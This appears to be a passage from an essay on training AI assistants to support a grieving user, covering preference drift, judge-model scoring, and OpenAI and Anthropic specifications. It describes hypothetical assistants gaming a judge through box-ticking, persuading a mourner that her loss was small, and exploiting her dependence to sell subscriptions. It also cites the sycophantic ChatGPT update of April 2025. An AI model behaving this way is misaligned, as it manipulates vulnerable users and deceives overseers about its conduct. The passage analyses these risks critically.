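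Even a perfect calculation wouldn't stop the assistant from affecting her by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, meaning that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They tested the method on simulated recommendation systems, treating users' preferences as delicate. The method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulation assumed users grow more interested in whatever they see. Someone two weeks into mourning may be similarly unstable. An assistant that asks about her mother's paperwork every morning could deepen her grief without gaining anything.

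The method also lets a system take advantage of changes it didn't aim for. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the machine takes the short path. If the mourner became dependent on the assistant by accident, the objective would let it use her dependence to sell her a subscription.

### How the score comes back

Written rules still have the problem of proxies, because developers usually teach them by scoring compliance. Tan and colleagues point out that annotators comparing replies for training mostly judge them against standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than reporting their own preferences as users. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that existing methods can already teach norms. But the developer still turns those judgements into a number, and training raises the number whether or not the conduct improves.

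For example, a judge model might give credit for supporting the mourner's relationships whenever a reply mentions another person. The assistant would then learn to end every message by asking whether she has called her sister. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that it explains the reasons for its guidance and believes this makes good values more likely to develop in training. That may reduce this kind of box-ticking, but Anthropic presents the effect on values as a belief, not a test result.

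Training on a score for conduct can still produce an assistant that fools the judge, but the best reply to the objection is that it gives the assistant less reason to alter the person. Suppose the assistant persuades the mourner that her loss was small, and the judge doesn't notice the problem. Under the positive-emotion target, this scores higher than honest comfort because she ends up less sad. Under a score for conduct, it scores at most the same, because the judge evaluates the reply and not her mood.

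Using appropriateness as a rule has this advantage only if the user's reactions don't affect the score, so the judge should mark each reply without seeing what the user says next. If the judge reads a grateful answer first, the assistant gains by making the user grateful. Rules about outcomes cause the same problem. To apply Anthropic's wish for people to leave "feeling better off", a judge has to estimate how the user feels, which makes positive emotion the target again.

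Other training rewards can also outweigh the rules. OpenAI already had written rules against flattery when it released the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, but the update's training also rewarded users' approval. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' specifications, cites the update as an example of the gap between specifications and models' behaviour. If a score for conduct rates comfort and persuasion equally, even a small reward for users' approval can push training towards persuasion.

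### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always behave as their documents describe. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and found that, in emotional conversations, the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. The published figures come from internal evaluations and reviews by clinicians.

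A relative reduction doesn't show how many bad replies remain. If 10% of replies fell short before, 2% to 3.5% would fall short afterwards, but if 50% did, 10% to 17.5% would. OpenAI also wrote the standard, trained the model and ran the evaluation, so the result is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

The update covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as signs of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Most grief involves none of these. The update would apply to the mourner if she began to treat ChatGPT as her main source of emotional support, and the model should then encourage her to contact other people and seek professional help. This is narrower than the blanket rule that Anthropic warns against, but it could still hurt her. If her mother was the person she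 used to talk to, being told to talk to someone she knows may be painful, and an evaluation of the reply alone would still count it as a success.
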